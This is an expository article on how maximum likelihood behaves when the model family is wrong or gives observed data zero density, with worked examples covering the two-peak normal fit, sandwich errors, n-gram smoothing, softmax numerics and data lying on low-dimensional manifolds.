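# Maximum Likelihood under Misspecification and Disjoint Support, and What Other Divergences Learn Instead

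## Maximum likelihood and the model it settles on when none is right

Maximum likelihood is the standard method in statistics for fitting a probability model to data. A statistician chooses a family of probability distributions with adjustable parameters, and the method finds the parameter values that give the observed data the highest probability. R. A. Fisher promoted the method in the early twentieth century, and it is now widely used. Fitting a straight line by least squares is maximum likelihood with normally distributed errors. The first stage of training a large language model is also maximum likelihood, with network weights as the parameters and a large body of text as the data.

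The textbook argument for maximum likelihood assumes that one member of the chosen family is the true distribution of the data. Given that and some smoothness, the estimate approaches the true parameters as data accumulate, and no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. But real data almost never exactly follow a normal curve or any other formula chosen in advance. When no member of the family is true, the estimate generally approaches the member closest to the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions. That model is good for some purposes and poor for others, and minimizing a different measure of mismatch can give a different model from the same data and family.

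### Density, support and likelihood

A density is a function p(x) that describes how a distribution spreads its probability over the possible values of x. The area under the density between two points is the probability of landing between them. The density at a single point is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01 has a density of about 40 at its centre. For discrete outcomes, such as words, the probabilities themselves replace the density. The support of a distribution is the region where it puts its probability. The support of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is that interval. The support of a normal distribution is the whole number line, because its density gets very small far from the centre but never reaches zero.

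A parametric model is a family of densities q_θ, one for each setting of the parameters θ. For example, the normal family consists of the densities N(μ, σ²), whose two parameters are the mean μ and the variance σ². Suppose the data x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from a distribution with unknown density p. The likelihood of θ is the model's density for the whole data set, which for independent draws is the product of the terms q_θ(xᵢ). It is called a likelihood because the data stay fixed and the parameter varies, as Geyer (2003) explains in *5601 Notes*. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners take natural logarithms and use the average log-likelihood, (1/n) Σ log q_θ(xᵢ). The maximum-likelihood estimate, θ̂, is the θ that maximizes both the likelihood and the average log-likelihood.

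The exponential model, a common choice for waiting times, has density λe^(−λx) for positive x. Its average log-likelihood is log λ − λx̄, where x̄ is the sample average. Setting the derivative 1/λ − x̄ to zero gives the estimate λ̂ = 1/x̄, whether or not the waiting times really follow an exponential distribution.

### What the average log-likelihood converges to

As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value under the data, E[log q_θ(X)], by the law of large numbers. Writing log q_θ as log p minus log(p/q_θ) and averaging both parts under the data gives the identity on which everything else rests:

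E[log q_θ(X)] = −H(p) − KL(p‖q_θ)

Here H(p) = −E[log p(X)] is the entropy of the data distribution, and KL(p‖q_θ) = E[log(p(X)/q_θ(X))] is the KL divergence from the data to the model, or forward KL. Entropy does not depend on θ, so raising the expected log-likelihood lowers the forward KL by the same amount. The θ that maximises the expected log-likelihood therefore also minimises the forward KL.

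The forward KL is the average amount, per observation, by which the model's log density falls below the true log density. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two densities agree. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, shows that it equals (μ₁ − μ₀)²/2σ² for two normals with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same standard deviation σ. This is half a nat (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) when the means are one standard deviation apart, and 4.5 nats when they are three apart. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are equal in this example, but in general they differ, sometimes enormously.

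The identity requires both densities to refer to the same underlying measure, for example both per unit of length or both as probabilities on the same list. A distribution that lives entirely on a curve in the plane has no density per unit of area, so for such data the right-hand side cannot be written down. Infinite terms also cause problems. If the entropy is finite and the KL is infinite, both sides equal minus infinity, and the identity cannot rank that model against another with the same defect. If the entropy is infinite, the right-hand side may subtract one infinity from another. Patilea (2001), in *Convex Models, MLE and Misspecification*, avoids the problem of infinite entropy by comparing members of the family with each other instead of with the truth. The best member is then the density p₀ for which E[log(p₀(X)/q(X))] is at least zero for every other q in the family.

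If we measure the same lengths in centimetres instead of metres, every log density drops by log 100 (about 4.6), the entropy rises by the same amount, and the KL doesn't change. So unless we know the entropy, we can use log-likelihoods to compare models on the same data, but not to tell how well any one of them fits.

### The best wrong model

*Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) calls a model well specified if the true distribution is in the family and misspecified otherwise, and adds that there are very few situations in which anyone should expect a well-specified model. Under misspecification no parameter value is true, but there is usually one that minimises the forward KL over the family. Statisticians call it the pseudo-true parameter, θ*, and call the density q_θ* the KL projection of the truth onto the model. Khatib, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Misspecified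 Cramér-Rao Bound*, define θ* the same way but require the minimiser to be unique and every model density to be positive wherever the data can fall.

A simple target shows what kind of object this is. Let the data come half the time from N(−3, 1) and half the time from N(3, 1). The density has two well-separated peaks and almost nothing between them. Now fit a single normal N(μ, σ²). The data have mean 0 and variance 1 + 9 = 10, so the expected squared distance from μ is 10 + μ², and the expected log-likelihood is

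−½ log(2πσ²) − (10 + μ²)/(2σ²)

The second term is best at μ = 0, whatever σ is. Setting the derivative in σ² to zero gives σ² = 10, a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16. The expected log-likelihood at that point is −2.570 nats. The entropy of the two-peak target is about 2.108 nats, so the remaining KL is 2.570 − 2.108, or about 0.46 nats. This is the smallest value of this KL for any single normal, so more data will not reduce it.

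| | Two-peak truth | Fitted normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Density at 0 | 0.004 | 0.126 |
| Density at 3 | 0.199 | 0.080 |
| Probability between −1 and 1 | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Probability further than 6 from 0 | 0.1% | 5.8% |

The fitted model has its highest density at 0, between the two peaks, where data are rare. Its density there is about 28 times the true density. Of every thousand samples drawn from the model, about 248 fall within 1 of zero, compared with about 23 of every thousand real data points. If the two peaks were two kinds of photograph, about a quarter of the generated images would be halfway between them and resemble neither.

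This happens because the forward KL is an average over the data. Excess density between the peaks adds almost nothing to that average directly, since hardly any data fall there. It raises the divergence indirectly, because probability spent in the gap is not available at the peaks. This is why the model's density at 3 is 0.080, while the data density there is 0.199. A normal centered on the right-hand peak, N(3, 1), would produce samples that all look like real data. But half of the real observations sit near −3, six standard deviations away, where its log density is about −19. Its forward KL is 8.3 nats, eighteen times that of the broad fit. If the data and model swap roles in the divergence, the best fit from the same family does sit on one peak. Under the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, the fitted width changes.

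*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) contains the same experiment in two dimensions, with a round Gaussian fitted to a mixture of Gaussians. The maximum-likelihood fit gives no data point an extremely small probability and puts a lot of its mass where there are no data.

### What the wrong model still gets right

The two-peak fit has the correct mean, 0, and the correct variance, so it is good enough for someone who only wants the mean of the data. The calculation above used only the target's mean and variance, so the result holds for any target that has them. *Likelihood with an incorrect model* (Breheny, 2025) fits a normal to data from a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve on the positive numbers, and gets the correct mean and variance but the wrong skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails). The estimate of the mean is also less precise. Breheny puts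 the loss at 12 per cent, which is consistent with a comparison against a gamma model whose rate parameter is already known.

Like normal models, the exponential model estimates the mean correctly whatever the true distribution of the waiting times, because its fit, λ̂ = 1/x̄, implies a mean of 1/λ̂ = x̄. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, proved that a wrong likelihood gives a consistent estimate of a mean, one that approaches the right value as the sample grows, if and only if its family is linear exponential. This means that, apart from a term that does not depend on the mean, the log density is a straight-line function of the observation. The Poisson, the Bernoulli (yes-or-no), the exponential and the normal with fixed variance all qualify.

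Fitting a Laplace distribution does not generally recover the mean. Its log density falls linearly with the absolute distance from the centre, so maximum likelihood places the centre at the sample median. The median equals the mean for symmetric distributions, but not for a gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 1, where the fitted centre converges to 3.67 while the mean is 4. A larger sample does not remove this difference. Both models are misspecified for gamma data and both converge, so whether the limit is useful depends on which features of the true distribution the model family preserves.

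The most familiar case of harmless misspecification comes from regression. Least squares is the maximum-likelihood method for normal errors, and it also performs well when the errors are not normal. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends this result to Bayesian methods, showing that a flexible prior on the regression function, combined with an assumption of normal errors, still recovers the function when the errors follow some other distribution.

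### White's theorem and its conditions

Convergence to the pseudo-true parameter is a theorem, and it has conditions. Two people reached versions of it independently in the 1960s, Berk from the Bayesian side and Huber from the classical one. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, brought the pieces together and put the KL interpretation at the centre. The maximum-likelihood estimate converges to a well-defined limit, the minimiser of the forward KL, and around that limit its errors are approximately normal:

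√n(θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, A⁻¹BA⁻¹)

Here A is minus the expected second derivative of log q_θ at θ*, which measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves there. B is the variance of the first derivative at θ*, which measures how much single observations move the estimate. A and B generally differ when the model is wrong, and statisticians call A⁻¹BA⁻¹ the sandwich. If the model is correct, A equals B and the formula reduces to A⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information.

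With the two-peak target, A and B are both 1/10 for the mean, so the textbook formula gives the right answer. For the variance, A and B differ. The normal model implies that the estimate σ̂² has variance 2σ⁴/n = 200/n, but its actual variance is (138 − 100)/n = 38/n, where 138 is the target's fourth moment. With a thousand observations, the model-based standard error is 0.45 and the true one is 0.19. The textbook standard error is more than twice the true one because a normal distribution with the same variance produces more outlying values than two compact clusters do. For other targets it can be too small. In the exponential example, the sandwich standard error is S/(x̄²√n), where S is the sample standard deviation, and the textbook one is 1/(x̄√n). The two agree only if the standard deviation of the data equals the mean, as it does for exponential data.

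White showed that the standard tests (Wald, Lagrange multiplier and likelihood ratio) are not valid under misspecification and can be replaced with versions based on the sandwich. He also showed that a clear difference between A and B, when both are estimated from the data, is evidence that the model is wrong. For the variance parameter in the two-peak case, A is 0.005 and B is 0.00095, a difference large enough to detect with a moderate sample.

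The conditions for convergence are mostly mild. Breheny requires the log-likelihood to be continuous in the parameters, the estimate to stay within a bounded region of parameter space, and some function with a finite average under the data to bound the size of the log-likelihood for all parameter values at once. Approximate normality also requires smooth derivatives and an invertible A. Requiring a unique minimiser is a more substantial restriction. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an artificial example in which uniqueness fails. The model contains normals with variance 1 whose mean is at most −1 or at least 1, and the truth is N(0, 1). The means −1 and 1 both give the minimum KL, half a nat. The sample average is close to 0 in large samples, and the estimate is 1 when that average is slightly positive and −1 when it is slightly negative, so it keeps switching between the two however large the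 sample gets.

Uniqueness can also fail when two members of the family agree wherever the data fall and differ elsewhere, because the observations then carry no information about which to prefer. The first kind of failure can't occur in a convex family, one that contains every mixture of any two of its members. Patilea shows that the best density in such a family is unique wherever there are data. The single-normal family is not convex, since a mixture of two normals is usually not normal, but its expected log-likelihood has one peak, so the best normal in the two-peak example is still unique.

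Even when the conditions for a large-sample result hold, the approximation may be poor at the sample size in use. Geyer points out that a limit theorem gives no way to tell whether it is, and suggests checking by simulation.

### Bayesian fitting ends up in the same place

Bayesian inference combines a prior distribution over θ with the likelihood to give a posterior distribution. In large samples, averaging over the posterior does not soften the effect of a wrong model, because the posterior concentrates around the same KL minimiser. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed this under the conditions that the minimum is finite, the prior puts enough mass near the minimiser, and the model is not too complex. For a mixture of normals with a flexible mixing distribution, they obtained a rate of about log n/√n, nearly as fast as for an ordinary parametric model. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified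 Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where positive prior mass near the best density, the usual requirement when the model is correct, is not enough under misspecification.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior becomes normal with the right centre, but with covariance A⁻¹/n instead of the sandwich, so its width can be wrong. Their example is a normal model with unknown mean and variance fixed at 1, applied to data with a different variance σ². The posterior interval has a half-width proportional to 1/√n, but a valid one needs σ/√n. For the two-peak data, where σ² = 10, a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true mean about 46 per cent of the time. When the data are less spread out than the model assumes, the interval is too wide. More data do not correct either error, because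 both widths shrink at the same rate.

### How much the limit is worth

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether sandwich standard errors are worth using. David Freedman, whom Breheny quotes, doubted that applied workers should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". Freedman's essay *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2012) adds that if the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors, and the correction hardly matters. Defenders answer that the sandwich does no harm when the model is right and protects when, for example, only the variance is wrong. The two-peak fit suggests that the value of the correction depends on what is being estimated. The fitted mean is also the true mean, so a valid standard error for it is useful. The same number would be the standard error for the location of the fitted peak,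 but the true distribution has no peak there.

Maximum likelihood is also not always the most precise way to estimate the pseudo-true value. Khatib and colleagues consider N measurements of one quantity, in which the first has a tiny variance ε and the others have variance σ², while the model assumes σ² for all of them. The pseudo-true parameter is the correct value, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the plain average. With ten measurements, σ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the average has a variance of 0.09, while the first measurement alone has a variance of 0.01. The sandwich formula gives the variance of the average, not a lower bound for every unbiased estimator, although signal-processing papers have often treated it as one. Improving on the average requires knowing which measurement is more precise, and the model does not include that information.

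Despite these defects, maximum likelihood still works in its own terms. Even when the family is badly wrong, the estimate converges to a well-defined limit, with errors whose size can be computed. Every part of White's theorem applies to the two-peak fit, which is about as unsuitable a model as one could choose for that target. Maximum likelihood breaks down when the KL divergence is infinite. Kleijn and van der Vaart assume from the outset that it is finite, which, with log 0 equal to minus infinity, implies that the best model has positive density at the observations. Normal densities never reach zero, so a normal family gives a finite KL divergence for any target that has a density, a finite variance and a finite entropy. A uniform density is zero beyond its edges, so one observation there takes the likelihood of the entire data set to zero.

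## When the model gives an observed point zero density

The likelihood is a product, so a single zero factor makes it zero. If a model gives 999 of 1,000 observations a density of 1 and the last a density of 0, the first 999 terms of the log-likelihood are each log 1 = 0. The last is log 0, which counts as minus infinity because log x falls without limit as x approaches zero. The sum is minus infinity, and so is the average over the 1,000 observations. A model that fits the first 999 observations badly and also gives the last a density of 0 has the same log-likelihood, so the criterion can't rank the two.

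### A family of intervals

The uniform distribution on [θ, θ+1] has density 1 inside the interval and 0 outside. Its likelihood is therefore 1 if the interval covers every observation and 0 if it misses any. Suppose the data are 0.2 and 0.9. Covering 0.2 requires θ ≤ 0.2, and covering 0.9 requires θ ≥ −0.1. The likelihood is 0 outside the range −0.1 ≤ θ ≤ 0.2 and 1 within it, so every θ in that range is a maximum-likelihood estimate.

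Adding a third observation, 1.5, makes the likelihood zero for every θ, because covering it requires θ ≥ 0.5, which contradicts θ ≤ 0.2. The likelihood is therefore the same at θ = 0.2, which misses one point by 0.3, as at θ = 1,000, which misses all three by almost a thousand.

With only the first two observations, the zeros were useful because they ruled out impossible values of θ. This constraint is very informative if the family is correct. For data that are uniform on [0, 1], the permitted range of θ has an average length of 2/(n+1), which is 0.67 for two observations and 0.002 for a thousand. The error shrinks like 1/n, faster than the 1/√n rate in White's theorem, which does not apply because the log density jumps at the edges of the support.

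A small misspecification reverses this. Let the data be uniform on [0, 1.2]. Some θ has nonzero likelihood only if the sample spans no more than 1, which has a probability of 48 per cent with ten observations and 0.1 per cent with fifty, so collecting more data eventually rules out every θ. Every member of the family misses at least a sixth of the true probability, so its forward KL is infinite. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that when the smallest KL over a family is infinite, it is unclear which member is closest. The estimate therefore has no pseudo-true parameter to approach. Enlarging the family can restore a pseudo-true parameter. For example, an equal mixture of the uniforms on [0, 1] and [0.2, 1.2] covers all the data, and its forward KL is only 0.05 nats.

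### How a good training loss can hide an infinite KL

The forward KL is infinite whenever the model gives probability zero to a region where the data have positive probability. For example, it is infinite when the data lie on a curve in the plane and the model has a density over the plane, because such a model gives the curve probability zero. Zero density at a single point is not enough to make the forward KL infinite, since changing a density at one point changes no probabilities.

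Forward KL penalizes a model far more for giving zero density to some of the data than for putting probability where there is no data. If the data are uniform on [0, 1], a model uniform on [0, 2] puts half its probability outside the data's support, and its forward KL is log 2, about 0.69 nats. A model uniform on [0, 0.999] puts no probability outside the support, but its forward KL is infinite because it gives zero density to 0.1 per cent of the data.

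The difference may not show up in a sample. Each observation has a 99.9 per cent chance of landing inside [0, 0.999], so 1,000 observations all land there with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. When that happens, the model's average training log-likelihood is 0.001, slightly higher than the true density's 0, even though the KL is infinite. It takes about 3,000 observations to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one lands outside the interval.

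Maximum likelihood routinely produces models like this. For example, if we fit a uniform distribution on [0, θ] to n points drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the estimate of θ is the largest observation, because the density 1/θ falls as θ rises and θ cannot be smaller than any observed point. The estimate falls short of 1 by 1/(n+1) on average, or about 0.1 per cent for 1,000 points. The family contains the true distribution and the estimate converges to the true value, yet the forward KL from the truth to the fitted model is infinite at every sample size. If the model was fitted to 1,000 points, a fresh sample of 1,000 has an even chance of containing a point above the old maximum, and any such point makes the held-out log-likelihood minus infinity.

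Climate scientists often fit yearly maximum temperatures with a generalised extreme value distribution, the standard model for yearly maxima. The fitted distribution often has a finite upper bound, so any hotter temperature has zero density. Risser, Zhang and Wehner (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, note that the estimated bound always lies above the largest temperature used in the fit, so only temperatures left out of the fit can exceed it. The hottest temperatures of the 2010 Russian, 2019 French and 2021 British Columbian heatwaves all exceeded the bounds estimated beforehand. A zero probability is useless for planning because it gives no return period.

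Risser and colleagues withheld 1,545 unprecedented readings from more than 600,000 yearly maxima at 7,992 weather stations, and compared them with bounds from several models. At Nanaimo in British Columbia, two models that treat each station separately gave a probability of 0.1 or less that the bound lay above the 2021 temperature, while two models that share information between nearby stations gave a probability of 1. Across the whole record, the best methods explained 69.5 per cent more of the impossible temperatures than the traditional one. Many of the zeros therefore came from fitting each station's short record separately.

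### Tails that are too light

A normal density is never zero, so any finite sample has a positive likelihood under it, but the forward KL can still be infinite. This happens when the data follow a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with density 1/(π(1+x²)) and much heavier tails than a normal. The log density of N(μ, σ²) contains the term −(x − μ)²/(2σ²), so its average under the data depends on the average of x². For the Cauchy, x² times the density approaches 1/π as x moves away from zero, so values between −T and T contribute about 2T/π to the average of x². This contribution is 63 for T = 100 and 636 for T = 1,000, and it grows without limit. Since the Cauchy's entropy is finite, the forward KL is infinite for every μ and σ. When the data have finite entropy, the forward KL to a normal is finite exactly when the variance is finite. For example, it is finite for Student's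 t distribution with three degrees of freedom but infinite with two.

When a normal model is fitted to Cauchy data by maximum likelihood, its light tails keep the estimates from settling as the sample grows. The fitted mean is the sample average, and the average of n standard Cauchy values is itself standard Cauchy, so the probability that it lies more than 1 from the centre is one half for ten observations and for ten million. The fitted standard deviation grows roughly like √n, and each tenfold increase in the data lowers the maximised average log-likelihood by about 1.15 nats. Refitting the model on growing subsets of the data makes this visible. *On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance* (2017) contrasts the maximum likelihood fit with a normal fitted by Wasserstein distance, whose estimates do settle.

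We can sometimes still say which model is best. *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (Lardy, Grünwald and Harremoës, 2023) compares members of a family by the average of log(q′/q) under the data distribution, which can be finite even if both members have infinite KL divergence from the truth. Patilea used the same method for data with infinite entropy. For Cauchy data and the family of all mixtures of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), every KL is infinite, but the equal mixture is the best member, by symmetry. The method requires a convex family in which at least one member gives positive probability wherever the data do. No member of the family of unit intervals does this for data on [0, 1.2].

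Reversing the direction of the KL does not by itself remove the problem. The exponential tilting estimator, which economists use for models that specify only certain averages of the data, is based on the KL from the model to the data. *Identification problem of the exponential tilting estimator under misspecification* (Sueishi, 2012) shows that the estimator's pseudo-true value is not identified if no distribution in the model has the same support as the data.

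### Unseen words

Older language models estimated probabilities by counting. The probability that "slippers" follows "ruby" was the share of occurrences of "ruby" in the training text that were followed by "slippers". These shares are maximum-likelihood estimates, and they give probability zero to any pair of words that the training text lacks. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* reports that Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words from a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows 844 million pairs, so at least 99.9 per cent of them never occur. Most of the missing pairs are nonsense, but some are ordinary English, and a single one in a test text makes the probability of the entire text zero. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so for such a text it is infinite or undefined.

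The traditional remedy was smoothing, which moves some probability from events in the training text to events missing from it. The simplest version adds one to every count. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,446 words, as in the chapter's corpus of restaurant queries, and some word occurs ten times, always with the same successor. Maximum likelihood gives that successor probability 1. Add-one smoothing gives it 11/1,456, or 0.8 per cent, and spreads the other 99.2 per cent over words that never followed. The loss on an unseen successor is then 7.3 nats instead of infinite. Adding 0.01 to each count instead gives the observed successor 41 per cent and raises the loss on an unseen one to 7.8 nats. The data are the same in both cases, so the loss on an unseen successor depends on a constant the modeller chose. Add-one smoothing distorts the probabilities too much for serious n-gram models, and practitioners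 moved to methods such as interpolation, which mixes estimates from longer and shorter contexts.

Current models split text into subword tokens, down to single letters if necessary, so a test text can't contain an unknown word. It will still contain sequences that the training text lacks. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the distribution of the training text gives every new text probability zero. Neural language models avoid these zeros with the softmax function. The network computes a score z, called a logit, for each token, and the token's probability is e^z divided by the sum of these exponentials over the vocabulary. Exponentials are always positive, so no token has probability exactly zero.

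The probability can get as close to zero as the logits allow, however. A token whose logit is 30 below the leading one has a probability of at most e⁻³⁰, about 10⁻¹³, and adds at least 30 nats to the total loss when it occurs. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a 30-nat loss on one of them raises the average loss by 0.03 nats and the perplexity by 3 per cent, whereas a zero count would make both infinite.

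A softmax gives every token positive probability, so a model that samples from it sometimes generates implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ puts their combined probability at a few per cent per step. At 3 per cent, a generation of 500 tokens almost certainly includes at least one. Deployed systems therefore usually sample only from the most likely tokens, enough to cover 90 or 95 per cent of the probability, and give the rest probability zero. If human writers choose an excluded token at 5 per cent of positions, a passage of 100 tokens contains none with probability 0.6 per cent. Any passage that contains one has a log-likelihood of minus infinity under the truncated distribution, so evaluations have to use the full softmax.

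### Zeros that come from rounding

A computed density can also be zero when its exact value is positive, because computers round very small numbers to zero. This is called underflow. In 64-bit arithmetic, the product of 324 densities of 0.1 rounds to zero, and adding their logarithms instead avoids the problem. Single densities can underflow too. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard normal density at x = 15 comes out as zero, and its logarithm as minus infinity. Computing the log density directly from −x²/2 − ½ log 2π gives the correct value, −113.4.

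Softmax has the same problem. If two tokens have logits 0 and −200 and the second one occurs, its probability q is about e⁻²⁰⁰, which underflows to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed loss is infinite when it should be 200. To get the gradient with respect to the second token's logit, the computer multiplies the derivative of −log q, which is −1/q and infinite at zero, by the derivative of q, which is q(1 − q) and therefore zero. The result is NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through the network's parameters at the next update. The true product is −(1 − q), which is almost exactly −1.

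Software avoids this by computing the logarithm and the softmax in one step, called log-softmax. It subtracts the largest logit from all of them, giving shifted logits z̃, and then computes

log q_k = z̃_k − log Σ_j e^(z̃_j)

In the example this is −200 − log(1 + e⁻²⁰⁰), which evaluates to −200. The term e⁻²⁰⁰ still underflows, but it is negligible next to 1. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) gives the rule that underflow matters only when the lost terms are significant compared with the rest of the sum. Subtracting the largest logit also prevents overflow, which starts at logits of about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits simplifies to q − p, the model's probabilities minus the target's, so each component is between −1 and 1.

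Confident correct predictions have the opposite error, in which the computed loss is zero when it should be positive. If the correct token's logit exceeds the log-sum-exp of the others by m, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and for large m the computer rounds 1 + e⁻ᵐ to 1. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) derives the threshold as m > b log 2 for a format with b significant bits, which is 5.5 for the 16-bit format bf16, 16.6 for 32-bit numbers and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) found that beyond the threshold the correct token's gradient vanishes while the other tokens keep theirs, and that this imbalance causes sudden jumps in the loss. In one small network learning modular arithmetic, such a jump cut test accuracy from 61 to 23 per cent, while the same network with a corrected loss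 reached 85 per cent. Maaz then found that the correction returns NaN gradients when every logit but one is minus infinity, as happens when a language model masks out later words, and proposed a version that avoids this.

*On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions* (Amos, November 2026) extends the analysis to the KL divergence itself. When p and q nearly agree, the terms p log(p/q) have mixed signs and are much larger than their sum, so rounding errors can exceed the result. Amos rewrites the forward KL as Σ p(eˢ − 1 − s), with s = log(q/p), whose terms are never negative. This works only when p and q are close. For two-token distributions with logits (−50, 0) and (50, 0), the forward KL is about 50 nats, but the method has to compute e¹⁰⁰ and overflows in 32-bit arithmetic. It can also return exactly zero for two slightly different distributions if the difference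 is lost to rounding when their logits are subtracted. An infinite or zero KL may therefore come from the formula rather than the model, and is worth recomputing in higher precision.

### Replacing infinity with a floor

Code that takes the logarithm of a probability or density often imposes a floor, such as 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹², to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. PyTorch limits the logarithms in its binary cross-entropy loss to −100 or above, because an infinite term would lead to multiplying zero by infinity and to infinite gradients. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Custom loss function causes loss to go NaN after certain epochs?*, a user who clamped the result after taking the logarithm still got NaN, because the gradient multiplies the clamp's zero slope by the logarithm's infinite slope. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm avoids this but changes the value of the loss. Some floors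 are only placeholders, such as the log-probability of −9999 that the documentation of *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob* in OpenAI's Java library gives for any token outside the 20 most likely.

| Floor | Penalty for a zero-density observation (nats) | Rise in average loss if 1 observation in 1,000 is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 0.018 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 0.028 |
| Logarithm limited to −100 | 100 | 0.1 |
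| Placeholder of −9999 | 9,999 | 10 |

None of these penalties comes from the data, yet they can change which model has the lowest loss. Suppose we fit a uniform distribution on [0, θ] to 1,000 lengths in metres, of which 999 lie between 0 and 1, the largest at exactly 1, and the last is 1.02. With θ = 1, the 999 points have zero loss and the last point incurs the floor's penalty. With θ = 1.02, the total loss is 1,000 × log 1.02, or 19.8 nats. A floor of 10⁻⁸ gives θ = 1 a total loss of 18.4, so the best model excludes the last point. A floor of 10⁻¹² raises that total to 27.6, so the best model includes it. Once a point's density is below the floor, the gradient of its loss is also zero, so gradient descent on that loss does not move the model towards the point.

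The choice of units also matters. Recording the same lengths in micrometres adds 13.8 nats to the loss of every covered point but leaves the penalty unchanged. Covering the last point then gives a loss 33.6 nats higher than leaving it out, before the penalty is counted. This exceeds the 27.6-nat penalty from a 10⁻¹² floor, so the fit with that floor also leaves the point out. Mixing a small share of a broad distribution into the model avoids this. The mixture is a proper density, so a change of units shifts all its log densities equally, and the modeller has to state how much probability to reserve for stray points.

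## Data on a lower-dimensional surface

In most of the earlier examples of infinite KL, a wider model would have made it finite. Widening does not help when the data lie on a curve in the plane, because every density over the plane gives the curve probability zero. Many researchers think that images and other high-dimensional data lie at least approximately on a lower-dimensional surface.

### The manifold hypothesis

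A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of D = 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. Almost every point in that space looks like television static rather than a handwritten digit, and a digit can vary in only a limited number of ways, such as its slant, size and stroke thickness. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that high-dimensional data lie on or near a smooth surface, or manifold, whose dimension d is much smaller than D. The surface may be curved and may consist of separate pieces, for example one for each digit.

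*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence that data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. Statistical estimates of the dimension of common image datasets are orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. Theory also provides indirect evidence, because the number of samples needed to estimate an arbitrary density grows exponentially with D, so models that learn from thousands of images must be exploiting some simpler structure.

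A single smooth surface is an idealisation, and according to *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026), it is often too restrictive for complex data. The dimension may vary across the data, and camera noise pushes real photographs slightly off any surface. Data close to a surface do have a density, and the KL to a suitable model is finite, but the density is so sharply peaked that many of the difficulties below remain.

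### A generator with few inputs

Some models also produce data on a lower-dimensional surface. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator network turns a short list of random numbers, the latent inputs, into an image. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that if there are fewer latent inputs than pixels, the outputs of a generator built from standard layers fill no volume in the space of images. The proof relies on the structure of the network, because some continuous functions map a line onto a whole square. Such a generator has no density over the full space, so its likelihood cannot be computed in the usual way.

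The KL divergence could still be finite if the model's surface contained the data's surface. But suppose the data are uniform on a line segment from −1 to 1, and the model is uniform on a segment of the same length that crosses it at the midpoint at a one-degree angle. The two segments are never more than 0.018 apart, but both KL divergences are infinite because the segments share only one point, which has probability zero under both distributions. In higher dimensions, two surfaces usually don't meet, just as two lines in a room usually miss each other. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that if both surfaces receive independent random shifts, the probability that they coincide over any region is zero. Both KLs are then infinite, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum.

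Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, reply that maximum likelihood remains sound in theory. The likelihood is zero for almost every parameter setting, but a non-negative function that is zero almost everywhere still has a well-defined maximum. They accept that the gradient is also zero almost everywhere, so it cannot guide gradient-based training. Their argument is incomplete even in theory, because if the generator's surface did pass through every observation, the density there would not be finite, and the likelihood could not be used to rank two such generators.

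Li and Malik propose drawing samples from the model and minimising the squared distance from each data point to its nearest sample. A point at distance r contributes a gradient of size 2r, so distant points contribute the largest gradients. Li and Malik prove that this method has the same optimum as maximum likelihood under certain conditions, including that the model has a continuous density. A generator with fewer inputs than outputs has no such density, so for these models the method optimises a different objective from maximum likelihood.

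### A density that can rise without limit

When data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, a model with a density over the full space has a positive likelihood at every observation, but that likelihood has no upper limit. The most common example is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which feeds a few latent inputs through a network and adds normally distributed noise to every pixel, giving it a density everywhere.

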